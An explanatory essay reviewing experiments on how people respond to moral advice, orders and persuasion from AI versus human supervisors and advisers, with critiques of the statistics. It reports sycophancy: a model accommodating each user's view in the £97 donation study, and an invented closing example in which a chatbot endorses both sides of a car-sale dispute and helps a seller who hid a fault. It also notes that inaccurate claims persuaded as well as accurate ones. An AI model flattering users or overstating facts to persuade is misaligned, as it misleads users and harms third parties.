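In *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors* (2025), Xu, Zhao and Yu tested moral advice in six vignette experiments with 1,642 people, including 179 in pilot studies. The detailed figures come from their 2024 preprint, *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors are less likely to be followed*, whose English text is a machine translation. The journal abstract has the same number of participants and main findings.

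Participants imagined being an employee and said how much they would give to a good cause. Some then learned that their manager was a human, and others that it was an algorithm. They read an email from the manager recommending a particular amount, with the same wording in both cases, and chose again.

The manager's recommendations were demanding. In the first experiment, employees could volunteer for up to 832 hours of environmental work a year, or 16 hours every weekend. The manager recommended 416 hours, or a full working day each weekend. In the donation experiments, the manager recommended donating 5,600 yuan of a 10,000 yuan bonus.

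The researchers measured the response with a compliance score, the share of the distance from the first choice to the advised choice that a person moves after the advice:

compliance = (final choice − first choice) / (advised choice − first choice)

Someone who planned to give 100 hours, read advice to give 416, and settled on 250 moved 150 of the possible 316 hours toward the advice, for a score of 0.47. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1.

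| What the supervisor recommended | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 416 hours a year of environmental work | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 98,000 steps in a week, sponsored for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 5,600 yuan for a team member in sudden hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 5,600 yuan after an earthquake, with the donation counted in the employee's appraisal | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5,600 yuan for a colleague's sick child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
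| 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 (impersonal AI), 0.62 (human-like AI) |

In the first experiment, someone who had planned 100 hours would, based on these averages, change to about 312 after the human's email and 207 after the algorithm's. The AI's advice still seems to have had a considerable effect, but it is hard to tell how much of the change the advice caused, because none of the experiments included people who chose twice without advice.

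The score is undefined for anyone whose first choice already matched the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it becomes extreme when the two are close. Someone who planned 400 hours and then cut that to 208 would score −12. Someone who went from 600 hours to 508 would score 0.5, which counts as following moral advice even though they now intend to give less.

Extreme scores may have distorted the first experiment. The standard deviation in the AI group was 1.46, but it can't be much above 0.5 if every score lies between 0 and 1. A single score of −12 among the group's 87 people would account for most of that spread, and without it the AI average would be about 0.48 instead of 0.34. An extremely high score is just as possible, and would mean the real gap was larger. Most of the later experiments had much less spread and still found a gap.

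The first result also weakened, from p = 0.047 to p = 0.067, when the researchers controlled for age, gender, and familiarity with and knowledge of AI. The walking result went from p = 0.018 to p = 0.050 with a longer list of controls, which included how reasonable the advice seemed. Neither change is very damaging, because random assignment had already made the groups broadly comparable. Controlling for reasonableness may also remove part of the effect, since people may find advice less reasonable because an algorithm gave it. But results this close to the usual 0.05 threshold are weak evidence individually. The case for a real difference depends on the fact that it recurred across six experiments, all by one team.

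The order of events is also a problem, because participants made their first choice before learning who managed them. The AI group therefore received the advice together with the news that an algorithm ran their department. Other researchers have found that management by algorithm makes employees less motivated to help others, because it depersonalises their colleagues. Learning that an algorithm was in charge might have lowered pledges, whatever it recommended. A group with an AI manager that gave no advice would show whether this happened.

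All the outcomes were also intentions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not do what they say they would.

### Worry about being judged

Xu and colleagues explain the gap by evaluation apprehension, the worry about being judged badly by whoever is watching or advising. An employee may give generously because a human manager would think less of someone who didn't. If an algorithm can't think less of anyone, that pressure is weaker. Guo and colleagues also list social evaluation among the ways AI can affect moral behaviour.

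In the experiment about the team member's hardship, participants rated afterwards how much they worried that the supervisor would look down on them. Worry averaged 4.25 with the human supervisor and 3.83 with the algorithm. Compliance tended to be about 0.1 points higher for each extra point of worry, so multiplying the 0.42 difference in worry by 0.1 gives an indirect effect of 0.04. Overall, compliance was 0.35 points higher with the human, so worry accounted for about a ninth of the difference.

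The same participants also rated how much of a mind the supervisor had. Psychologists who study mind perception distinguish agency, such as the ability to think, plan and communicate, from experience, such as the ability to feel pain or fear. Agency had an indirect effect of 0.06, slightly larger than that of worry, and the ability to communicate was the only part of agency with a clear effect of its own. The estimate for mind as a whole was so imprecise that perceived mind could explain nearly all of the gap or none of it, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer worry as the explanation. Participants gave both ratings after deciding what to donate, and some may have adjusted their ratings to fit the decision.

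The preprint reports a stronger result for the colleague's sick child, where worry is supposed to explain the whole gap. But the indirect effect of 0.05 and the remaining direct effect of 0.07 add up to 0.12, when they should equal the difference between the two groups, which was 0.25. The original or the translation may contain an error.

The earthquake experiment is a better test because the researchers varied whether participants had reason to worry about being evaluated. They told half of the 272 participants that the supervisor would evaluate everything they said and did, including this donation, and put it in a personal report. They told the other half that the supervisor would evaluate only their work, not the donation. Average compliance was 0.61 when the donation counted and 0.26 when it didn't. People complied clearly more with the human supervisor than with the AI only when the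 donation counted, and the gap between human and AI differed significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.033). The reported statistics imply that when the donation didn't count, people complied slightly more with the AI, by roughly 0.09, which could easily be chance.

This is good evidence that the human supervisor's advantage depends on being able to evaluate the employee. It would also explain why chatbots compare so well with human advisers in other experiments, since neither kind of adviser in those experiments was going to evaluate anyone.

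It is less clear whether people feared moral judgement. An employee who expects the donation to appear in an appraisal may donate simply to get a good one. A pilot study found that 50 people didn't regard charity drives like these as coercive, but its questions were about the company's activities, not a recommendation from a manager who would record the response. An experiment could separate shame from self-interest if the supervisor saw the donation but had no influence over pay or promotion.

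If worry about being judged explains why people pledge more volunteering to a human manager than to an algorithm, the gap in hours they actually volunteer may be smaller. People who want to impress a manager have a reason to promise more than they will deliver.

### Making the machine more human

People who tend to see human qualities in machines might respond to an AI supervisor much as they would to a person. Xu and colleagues measured this tendency in the experiment about the sick child. Among people with a weak tendency, compliance was 0.30 lower with the AI than with the human, a significant difference. Among people with a strong tendency, it was 0.19 lower, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that the tendency affects how people respond to an AI supervisor.

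That doesn't follow, because one effect can be significant and another not even when the two don't reliably differ. Here the effects differ by 0.11. Each has a standard error of 0.12, so the standard error of the difference is about √(0.12² + 0.12²) = 0.17. The difference is smaller than its standard error, and chance alone would often produce one this large.

The children's home experiment gives better support because it varied the AI itself. One group's manager was "Archie", introduced in the first person with a cheerful greeting, while another group read a third-person description of "Algorithm CyBer". Archie scored 0.62 and CyBer 0.42, a significant difference, so a name and a few friendly sentences closed two-thirds of the gap between CyBer and the human supervisor, who scored 0.72. The remaining gap of 0.10 could be due to chance, but with about 108 people in each group, the experiment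 was too small to show that Archie was as effective as a person. It also didn't measure worry about being judged, so participants may instead have complied more because Archie seemed likeable.

Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of design to companies that want AI managers to encourage good conduct. But friendly touches such as a first-person greeting could make employees more likely to comply with any request, including an unreasonable one like giving up every Saturday.

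The result may matter for language models, which already talk in the first person. The algorithms in these experiments sent one email and couldn't answer questions. An employee supervised by an LLM could ask why 416 hours was the right number, object that they have children, or negotiate. Such exchanges might make the supervisor more persuasive or expose weaknesses in its reasons, but the six experiments can't show which.

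### Orders to do wrong

An AI supervisor that is bad at getting people to be generous might be just as bad at getting them to be cruel, or people might welcome its orders as an excuse to be cruel. Leadership researchers tested both possibilities in four experiments with 1,701 people, published in 2024.

In the first, participants played a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They recommended a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent of a two-year-old. Their supervisor was either a senior specialist called Alex Davie or an AI program called CompNet. The supervisor then told them to cut $4,151, because a single parent would probably miss more days of work. A separate group rated this instruction 2.1 on a scale from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right).

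The researchers used the same compliance formula, but limited the influence of extreme scores. Participants moved 31% of the way towards the unfair figure when a human supervisor gave it and 24% when an AI did. Someone who had first recommended a $1,000 cut for Jamie Williams would raise it to about $1,980 under the human supervisor and $1,760 under the AI.

In another experiment, 320 people each recommended a bonus of up to 100 cents for a partner whose profile described an unemployed single parent. The supervisor predicted that the partner would be tired and distracted, and proposed 8 cents. Compliance was 0.40 with the human supervisor and 0.29 with the AI. Participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus, but the profile was fictitious and the researchers paid everyone in full.

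This experiment makes it less likely that the gap appears only in hypothetical situations, but it doesn't test obedience alone. Participants could earn up to 20 cents by matching the bonus to their partner's actual performance, so some may have moved towards 8 cents because they believed the forecast. The human supervisor also claimed to draw on experience and the AI on data, and people may have trusted experience more.

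The researchers suspected that people obey an AI less than a human because they think it has less of a mind. To test this, they gave one AI the name Alex Davie, a human-like voice and a supposed ability to feel emotions, and gave another a robotic voice and no emotions. Participants attributed more of a mind to the first AI, but compliance was 0.27 with both, compared with 0.37 with a human. In a further experiment, compliance was about the same with a human boss who had little compassion or foresight (0.26) as with an AI (0.27), but was 0.42 with a compassionate, far-sighted human boss. This second result fits the theory, but it might also arise because people ignore any boss they think is incompetent.

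Human-like features therefore helped an AI that asked for volunteers but not one that ordered an unfair pay cut. People may respond to warmth only when it suits the request. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which trust in an AI's moral recommendations depended on how well its communication style matched the severity of the situation. An AI that claims to have feelings may be unconvincing, or even repellent, when it argues for taking money from a single parent. But the two teams also used different descriptions, tasks and participants, any of which could explain the different results.

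Greater outrage at machines probably doesn't explain why people are less willing to follow immoral instructions from an AI than from a human. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that immoral decisions by AI provoked weaker moral reactions than the same decisions by humans, and attributed this to the belief that AI is less able to plan and to feel.

### Moral authority or authority in general?

An AI supervisor seems to lack some of the authority that comes with being the boss. People followed the AI less when it ordered unfair pay cuts as well as when it recommended generosity. A supervisor who orders an unfair cut relies on rank rather than moral standing, so the pay-cut experiments count against the explanation that people were simply rejecting the AI as a source of moral guidance.

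AI's authority may depend on the kind of task. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a study in which people conformed more to an AI than to a human when counting, and more to a human when interpreting the meaning of images. Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) similarly found that people preferred advice from machines for objective decisions and from humans for subjective ones. The AI supervisors may have had less influence because counting cannot settle how much to give a sick child's parents or how much to cut someone's pay, whether or not participants thought of these questions as moral.

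A single experiment could separate these explanations by having human and AI supervisors give advice in both directions. Participants might divide a real sum between themselves and a colleague, and the supervisor would then recommend giving a certain amount more or the same amount less. With invented compliance scores, the results could look like this:

| Recommendation | Human | AI, if it lacks authority in general | AI, if it lacks only moral authority |
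|---|---|---|---|
| Give the colleague £2 more | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Give the colleague £2 less | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The human's advantage for generous advice minus the human's advantage for selfish advice is zero if the AI lacks authority in general and 0.20 if it lacks only moral authority. Testing a third recommendation with no moral content, such as which of two equally good filing systems to use, would show whether a general loss of authority extends beyond decisions about how to treat other people.

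Comparing the existing studies can't replace this experiment, because people followed the human much further in the generosity experiments than in those on unfair cuts. The human's advantage over the AI was 0.19 to 0.35 for generosity and mostly around 0.1 for the unfair cuts, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the AI loses a larger share of its influence when it gives good advice. If an AI always had 70% of a human's influence, it would score 0.42 where the human scores 0.60, and 0.21 where the human scores 0.30, so the gap would be twice as large in the first case.

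The combined experiment would also have to be large. The gaps that Xu and colleagues found were about a third of a standard deviation. If a gap of that size existed for generous advice and disappeared for selfish advice, researchers would need about 1,400 people, by a standard calculation, to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly as many as took part in all six main experiments on generosity. If the gap only halved for selfish advice, they would need about four times that 1,400.

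If the loss is general, replacing managers with AI weakens good and bad instructions alike. It would then do the most damage in companies whose managers encourage decent behaviour, and offer some protection in companies whose managers don't. But a dishonest company may not need to order its staff to cheat if it can give the task to a machine, since machines tend to obey such orders more readily than people do.

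### An AI that fines, rewards and praises

A supervisor can also influence people by catching and penalising them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From overt deterrence to covert internalization*, tested this with a game in which people could earn more by lying. Forty-six people, mostly female and about 20 years old on average, guessed the result of a coin toss 120 times and, after seeing each result, reported whether they had guessed correctly. They earned 10 coins for reporting a correct guess and 1 for reporting a wrong one, and the total determined their payment. The computer had recorded their guesses, so it could identify every lie.

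In half of the rounds, an on-screen icon showed participants that an AI was monitoring them, and a lie cost 50 coins. Participants reported honestly in 98% of these rounds and in 85% of the unmonitored ones. The difference is larger than it looks, because half of the guesses were correct and gave participants no reason to lie. If people lied only after a wrong guess, they did so about 30% of the time without monitoring and 4% with it.

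The same people then played again without the icon, knowing only that the AI would monitor some rounds. Honesty was 94%, which corresponds to lying after about 12% of wrong guesses. They had just played the version with the icon, so they may have been cautious partly because of fines they had already paid.

The AI needed no moral authority to get these results. A successful lie gained 9 coins and a detected one lost 50, so even someone with no conscience should lie only if the chance of detection is below 18%, and the icon made detection certain. Monitoring had its clearest effect on people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for gain. Their honesty rose from 79% to 98%, as one would expect if participants were weighing the gain against the penalty.

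Rewards also increased honesty. In another version with 60 participants and no fines, the computer gave an unannounced bonus of 50 coins for five honest reports in a row. Honesty rose from 89% to 97%, and was 93% after the bonuses stopped. Wang and colleagues interpret the lasting improvement as a sign that participants had begun to internalise honesty. But nobody had told the participants that the bonuses were over, so some may have stayed honest hoping for another.

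Moral feedback had almost no effect. The AI sent another 62 people a message after each report, praising their noble character if they had been honest and asking whether the choice matched their principles if they had lied. Honesty was 88% before the messages, 89% while they appeared and 88% afterwards. The paper prints the wrong test statistic for this comparison, apparently copied from the experiment with bonuses, but the averages leave little doubt that honesty hardly changed. In a separate test, 111 people had rated the praise 7.5 out of 9 for how much it would encourage them to stay honest, so people were poor judges of what would influence them.

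Wang and colleagues suggest that praise from an anonymous machine has no effect because it does not reflect a real person's opinion. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their AI supervisors. It is plausible, but Wang and colleagues' study had no human supervisor to compare with the AI. Repeated praise for honesty might be just as ineffective from a person, especially if similar messages arrived every few seconds.

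## Whether moral advice changes what people do when money is at stake

People can agree with moral advice and still not follow it, especially if following it would cost them money. The die-roll task and the dictator game can reveal this, unlike ratings of how wrong an act is.

### Honest and dishonest advice about a die roll

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison of good and bad advice. In the study, 1,817 people did the die-roll task, in which each point they reported was worth £0.50, up to £3 for a six. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants what their reports had earned. One group got no advice. The other eight groups read a short text, written by either a person or an AI, that argued for either honesty or dishonesty. Four of these groups knew whether a person or an AI had written the text, and the other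 four knew only that the two were equally likely.

The human texts came from another 367 people, who could earn £3 if a reader did as they advised. The AI texts came from GPT-J, a 2021 model that the researchers trained further on the human texts. They had planned to use the older GPT-2, but chose GPT-J because it was open source and more capable. They screened the texts from both sources for coherence and clear advice, then used 20 from each.

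| Average report (3.5 if everyone is honest) | AI, source hidden | AI, source disclosed | Human, source hidden | Human, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to be honest | 4.01 | 4.07 | 3.93 | 3.88 |
| Advice to be dishonest | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.59 | 4.59 |

People who got no advice reported 3.99 on average, so they were already lying somewhat. Dishonest advice raised the average by about 0.6 points, or 30p per claim, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Honest advice made no detectable difference, and neither did disclosing the source. When participants in the hidden-source groups guessed who had written their text, 401 of 803 were right, as many as expected by chance. As in the studies of moral judgement, an AI's advice had about as much influence as a person's, but here only dishonest advice had a detectable effect.

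### Does bad advice work as an excuse?

Leib and colleagues suggest that dishonest advice gives people a justification for doing what they are already tempted to do. A participant who wants the £3 but expects to feel guilty can reason that someone recommended the lie, or that other people are probably lying too. Honest advice has to persuade the same participant to give up the money for nothing except perhaps a clearer conscience.

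The participants' ratings fit this explanation. Among those who knew who had written their advice, readers of dishonest advice rated inflated reports as more justifiable than readers of honest advice did (41 against 28 on a 100-point scale) and more common (76 against 67). But participants gave these ratings after the die roll, and the researchers warn that some may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. The comparison also leaves out people who got no advice, so it can't show whether dishonest advice made lying seem more acceptable or honest advice made it seem less so.

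People punish selfish behaviour less, but still punish it, when the selfish person had been advised to act that way. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let 633 Americans spend up to 20 points to punish people who had kept money that could have gone to a charity. Participants spent an average of 5.41 points if the person had received no advice, 4.34 if the person had been advised to be selfish and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous.

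Participants in the die-roll experiment may also have taken the advice as permission. It appeared in the study's instructions, after a line saying that it was there to help them decide. Someone who read an argument for lying there could reasonably infer that the researchers wouldn't mind a false report. Advice to be honest would then have had little effect, because participants already assumed that the researchers wanted honest reports. If so, the same argument for lying might be less effective outside a laboratory, where nobody in charge appears to have approved it.

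### Was there room for more honesty?

Honest advice may have failed because people who got no advice were already fairly honest. They reported an average of 3.99, and fully honest reports would average 3.5, so advice that stopped all the lying could have lowered the average by only 0.49. Dishonest advice could have raised it by 2.01, to 6.

AI-written dishonest advice raised the average report by 0.61, or about 30% of the possible increase. If AI-written honest advice had achieved 30% of the possible decrease, the average would have fallen by only 0.15, to 3.84. The average instead rose by 0.02, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31, which includes a fall of 0.15. An experiment this size would have detected a fall that small only about one time in six.

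Only 213 people got no advice, which limits the precision of every comparison, even when the four groups that read honest advice are combined. By a rough calculation, those four groups together averaged 3.97, and the data are compatible with honest advice having lowered reports by up to 0.25 points. The experiment therefore shows that honest advice did not eliminate most of the lying and that dishonest advice changed reports by more points than honest advice did, but it doesn't show that honest advice is less effective relative to the amount of dishonesty it could have removed.

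The earlier inequality for cheating helps explain why these claims differ. Nobody could catch a lie in this task, so a person lies if the gain *G* exceeds the moral cost *M*. Suppose dishonest advice lowers everyone's *M* by 20p and honest advice raises it by 20p. Dishonest advice then changes the behaviour of people whose *M* is just above *G*, while honest advice changes the behaviour of those whose *M* is just below it. If the first group is larger, dishonest advice will change more reports, even though both kinds of advice affect people's consciences equally.

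Most of the lies were also small. If everyone who lied had claimed a six, about a third of reports would have to be sixes to produce an average of 3.99. Without advice, only 21% were, compared with 17% expected by chance, so many people must have told smaller lies, such as reporting a two as a four. They may have considered themselves basically honest and assumed that advice to be honest was meant for other people.

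### A newer model and a game with room in both directions

A fairer test would use a situation in which people could easily behave either better or worse. *AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024) came close by using a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. Each earned 5 points if both cooperated and 2 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that person earned 1 and the other earned 7. Each point was worth £0.10. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, participants chose to cooperate 50.6% of the time.

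About 400 of the experiment's 500 participants could talk for up to four minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to promote either cooperation or defection. Some of them knew which choice both their chatbot and their partner's favoured. The others didn't know that either chatbot was biased.

Among the participants who didn't know about the bias, only the chatbot that promoted defection changed what people did. The die-roll experiment found the same asymmetry, although here there was plenty of room for more cooperation, because about half of the participants could have been expected to defect without advice. But with roughly 100 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a change of 14 percentage points.

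The two chatbots also didn't have equally good arguments. Defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does (7 points instead of 5, or 2 instead of 1), so a chatbot that recommends it can truthfully appeal to self-interest. In the researchers' example, the chatbot promoting cooperation falsely claimed that cooperating would maximise the player's earnings, and some participants may have noticed the error. An appeal to fairness towards the partner could have worked better, but the example doesn't include one.

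Participants who knew about the bias followed the chatbot in both directions, although the researchers had predicted that they would ignore it. They probably did so because they knew their partner was getting the same recommendation. Many people will cooperate if they expect the other person to, and participants' expectations about their partner shifted in the direction the chatbots promoted. Good advice may therefore be more effective when it also gives people a reason to believe that others will follow it. Someone deciding whether to report a die roll honestly gets no such reassurance, and neither does a seller who suspects that every other seller is hiding a fault.

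DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom (2026), in *Decision making following advice from humans and AI*, registered a larger test, a dictator game for 1,200 people, with data collection due to end in November 2026. Before dividing $10 with a stranger, participants get no advice, or advice from a person or an AI to keep either $5 or $8. If people who get no advice give away about $3, as is common in similar games, following the fair advice would mean giving $2 more, and following the selfish advice would mean giving $1 less. Fair advice would then have more room to change what people give than selfish advice, the reverse of the die-roll experiment. If selfish advice still has the larger effect, lack of room will no longer be a good explanation for the asymmetry.

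### Human advice and AI advice about generosity

In the die-roll experiment, the advisers had a position to argue for. Ordinary advisers may just describe the options, and what they mention can matter more than who they are. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that advice from either people or AI made players more prosocial in three games, but human advice did so more. Players also preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it.

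In the stag hunt, two players can each take a safe 50 tokens or try for 100, which they get only if both try. In the public goods game, each player has 100 tokens and can put any number of them in a shared fund, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. Each token contributed returns 0.75 tokens to each player, so the giver loses 0.25 and the other player gains 0.75. Babin and Chauhan report that advice raised the chance of trying for the larger prize in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to the fund by 19%, and giving in a third game, the dictator game, by 8%.

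The wording of the advice could account for much of the human advantage. The appendix to Babin and Chauhan's 2024 preprint of *Chatbot or Humanaut?* reproduces the AI's advice, which mostly lists considerations on both sides. For the dictator game, it mentions that an equal split may feel fair, but that giving nothing maximises the player's own tokens. For the public goods game, it recommends starting with a moderate contribution, then adds that a player who expects the other to give nothing may be better off doing the same. The human advisers had just played the games, and their advice appealed more to social norms. An AI that recommended an equal split outright might have done at least as well as the human advisers.

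In some versions of the experiment, players also chose their source of advice, and people who choose to hear from another person may already be more cooperative. Another version avoided this problem by assigning the source at random without telling players which it was. The stakes were small throughout, because a token was worth one US cent and only one of the three games counted towards payment. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that players respond to the kind of advice people tend to write than that they reject generous advice because it comes from a machine.

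### Advice about a £97 prize

In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the advice came in a live conversation instead of a prepared text. Before splitting the £97 lottery prize with a charity, participants talked to ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or got no advice. About 149 of the 572 participants served as advisers, so about 423 made a decision.

| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
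|---|---|---|
| From the language model | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| From another person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the paper's title goes a little too far in stating that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. The group advised by the model gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, with a confidence interval from roughly £10 less to £1 more. The model's advice almost certainly didn't make people much more generous, but it could have made them noticeably less so. A Bayesian analysis also found only weak evidence of no effect, with the data about 2.4 times as likely if the model's advice made no difference as if it did.

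Participants nevertheless rated the model as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing. Evidently, people don't always change what they do when they find an adviser convincing. The model also wrote about eight times as much per conversation (525 words against 65) and was more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations.

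One reason may be that the model recommended so little change. It named a sum in 64% of its conversations, and these sums averaged £36.70, only £6.30 more than people gave without any advice. If everyone who heard a sum had given exactly that amount, and everyone else had given what they would have without advice, the average donation would have risen by about £4. An experiment of this size had slightly more than a one in four chance of detecting that increase. A 90% chance would have required about 750 people in each group.

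When Maier and colleagues gave the model the decision directly, without a conversation, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an adviser. But in conversation with users, its suggestions were similar to those of the human advisers, which averaged £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated each user's perspective, a tendency closely related to sycophancy. The instructions for both kinds of adviser also included an example of a £47 donation, which may have drawn their suggestions towards the middle.

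This gap is a problem for studies that ask a model a moral question in isolation and assume users will get the same advice. A researcher who ran only the direct test would have concluded that the model urges people to give everything away. If the model had done this in conversation, and people had moved even a fifth of the way from £30.40 to £97, the average donation would have risen by about £13, which this experiment would very probably have detected.

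Two features of the design may also have limited the effect of advice. Participants in the advice groups stated a first choice before the conversation, and some may have wanted to stay consistent with it. First choices accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in final ones, although this would also happen if people had settled views. Participants had only a chance of winning the money, and someone who doubts that they will win has little reason to think hard about whether £25 or £35 is right.

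### When the model has a goal

Persuasion, unlike advice, aims at a conclusion chosen beforehand. In the £97 experiment, researchers described the decision to ChatGPT-5.5 and told it to stay on topic, but did not tell it whether a larger donation would be better. When researchers instruct a model to increase donations, people do give more.

White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked 1,952 people to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate among the most effective in the world. Talking to a model that argued for the foundation increased donations to it by 46.6% compared with a control conversation. An average donation of 40 cents, for example, would rise to about 59 cents. Reading a fixed message written by a model increased donations by 28.7%. A later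 version of the study, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, gives 45.9% for the conversation and the same figure as before for the message.

Participants in this experiment couldn't keep any of the dollar. Every extra cent for the foundation came from another charity, so changing their minds cost them no money. The result shows that a model can change which cause people support, perhaps taking money from one they care about more, but not that it can get them to give up their own money. A conversation wasn't essential, since the fixed message had more than half the effect.

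In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read six short appeals for cancer charities, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people, without knowing who had written which. They could divide money among the charities or keep it, but the sum was only 10 cents. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the average GPT-4.5 appeal received 14.2% of the money and the average human appeal 12.7%. In the second, with 642 people, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%, even though the human writers could earn a $10 bonus for the most successful appeals.

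These differences are small, at less than a third of a cent per appeal. All the participants read appeals, so the experiments can't show whether the appeals increased total giving or only changed which charity received the money. When people see six requests at once, a better-written one can draw donations away from the others.

The best evidence that a model can persuade people to give up their own money comes from the last study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its 2,888 participants could each keep a £1 bonus or donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser, or with a model about an unrelated topic. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years, and they earned £140 an hour.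 The researchers instructed Claude to increase donations by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3p and the fundraisers increased it by 6.6p. More people donated after talking to Claude than after talking to a fundraiser, and those who donated also gave more. Participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, but neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect by then, so there is no sign that Claude made people more generous in general.

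Hackenburg and colleagues' other studies, on political opinions, suggest why the model did so well. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for elite debaters, and it wrote them almost instantly. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations that contained more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If the same holds for donations, a model could increase giving by overstating what a pound can do, without many donors noticing.

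### Why advice and persuasion can have different results

One model added 21p to the average donation from a £1 bonus, but another didn't measurably increase giving from a £97 prize. Chance and sample size are unlikely to explain the difference, because the same share of £97 would be almost £21, and Maier and colleagues' data for the prize make a rise of much more than £1 unlikely.

| Experiment | What the AI's text was meant to do | What people gave up by following it | Result |
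|---|---|---|---|
| Leib and colleagues, honest advice | Argue for an honest report | Up to £2.50 | No detectable change |
| Maier and colleagues | Discuss the decision | Part of a £97 prize, if they won | No detectable change |
| White and colleagues | Argue for a particular charity | Nothing | 46.6% more to that charity |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Increase donations | Part of a £1 bonus | 21.3p more per person |

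The most obvious difference is the model's goal. A model with the goal of increasing donations pushes everyone in the same direction, while a model without a goal may suggest £20 to one person and £50 to another, so its effects partly cancel out on average. The amount of information can't explain the contrast by itself, because ChatGPT-5.5 also wrote far more than the human advisers and often gave facts about the charity, with no visible effect on donations.

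Seeking advice also differs from being persuaded in who takes the initiative. Someone seeking advice decides what to ask, may announce a plan at the start, and can stop once the plan is approved. More than a third of the conversations about the £97 prize ended without the model naming a sum. A persuader can keep raising new reasons whatever the person asks. In White and colleagues' study, a fixed message persuaded people without any back-and-forth. Initiative therefore probably matters less than having a goal, although the participants had no money of their own to lose.

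The experiments also measured change from different baselines. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude with a conversation about something else, so their estimate includes any effect of spending ten minutes thinking about a charity. In the £97 experiment, people who got no advice had no conversation, but they still read about the charity and had to decide how much to give it. White and colleagues' participants divided the same money between two charities, so their choice didn't involve generosity. People may also find it easier to give away most of a £1 bonus than most of £97, even if they only have a chance of receiving the £97.

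These differences suggest that ordinary moral advice has little effect on generosity because it rarely recommends giving much, not because people ignore machines when their own money is involved. Repeating the £97 experiment with three sets of instructions for the same model would test this. One version would only discuss the decision, another would recommend the sum it judged best before the user shared a plan, and the last would try to increase the donation. If the second version raised donations nearly as much as the third, a clear recommendation would be enough. If only the third raised them, larger donations would require persistent pressure, which is harder to defend as advice.

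Writing with a goal can't be enough, however, because the texts encouraging honesty about the die roll were written with one too. Their human authors could earn money by making readers honest, and GPT-J learned from those authors, yet reports didn't noticeably change. GPT-J was a weak model by current standards, and none of these experiments asked a newer one to get people to report a die roll honestly. But even a much better writer would have had little to tell the participants, since everyone who rolls a two already knows that reporting a five is a lie. A potential donor, by contrast, may not know what a pound can do for a child.

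Advice to be honest may affect the car seller as little as it affected the people rolling dice, but an adviser who mentions the buyer's repair bill may give him a new fact to weigh against the money, as Claude did for the donors.

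## When an adviser approves what the user already wants

Someone can ask for moral advice in good faith and get help doing wrong. In this invented exchange, the man with the faulty gearbox has sold his car without mentioning the fault. A week later, the buyer discovers it and asks him to pay half of the £1,200 repair. He tells a chatbot that he sold an old car as seen, that the buyer took a test drive and was happy, and that she now wants £600. He asks whether he is wrong to say no. The chatbot replies that his frustration is understandable, that she had every chance to inspect the car, and that he can treat the sale as final.

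That evening, the buyer asks the same chatbot about the same sale. She writes that the seller knew the gearbox slipped and kept quiet, and asks whether she is being unreasonable. The chatbot replies that she isn't, because the seller hid a fault she couldn't have found, and that asking for only half is generous.

Everything the seller wrote was true, but he left out that he had known about the fault, and the chatbot didn't ask. It accepted his account of a buyer who had changed her mind, and its answer was reasonable given what he had told it. If he now asks for a firm but polite message turning her down, the chatbot will help him keep money he got by misleading her, and he will probably send the message with less doubt than he had before he consulted the chatbot.

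### Telling both sides of the story

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this two-sided test on 11 models in *ELEPHANT*. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. The community had sided with the poster in every case. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and the models then judged both versions, saying only whether the narrator was in the wrong.

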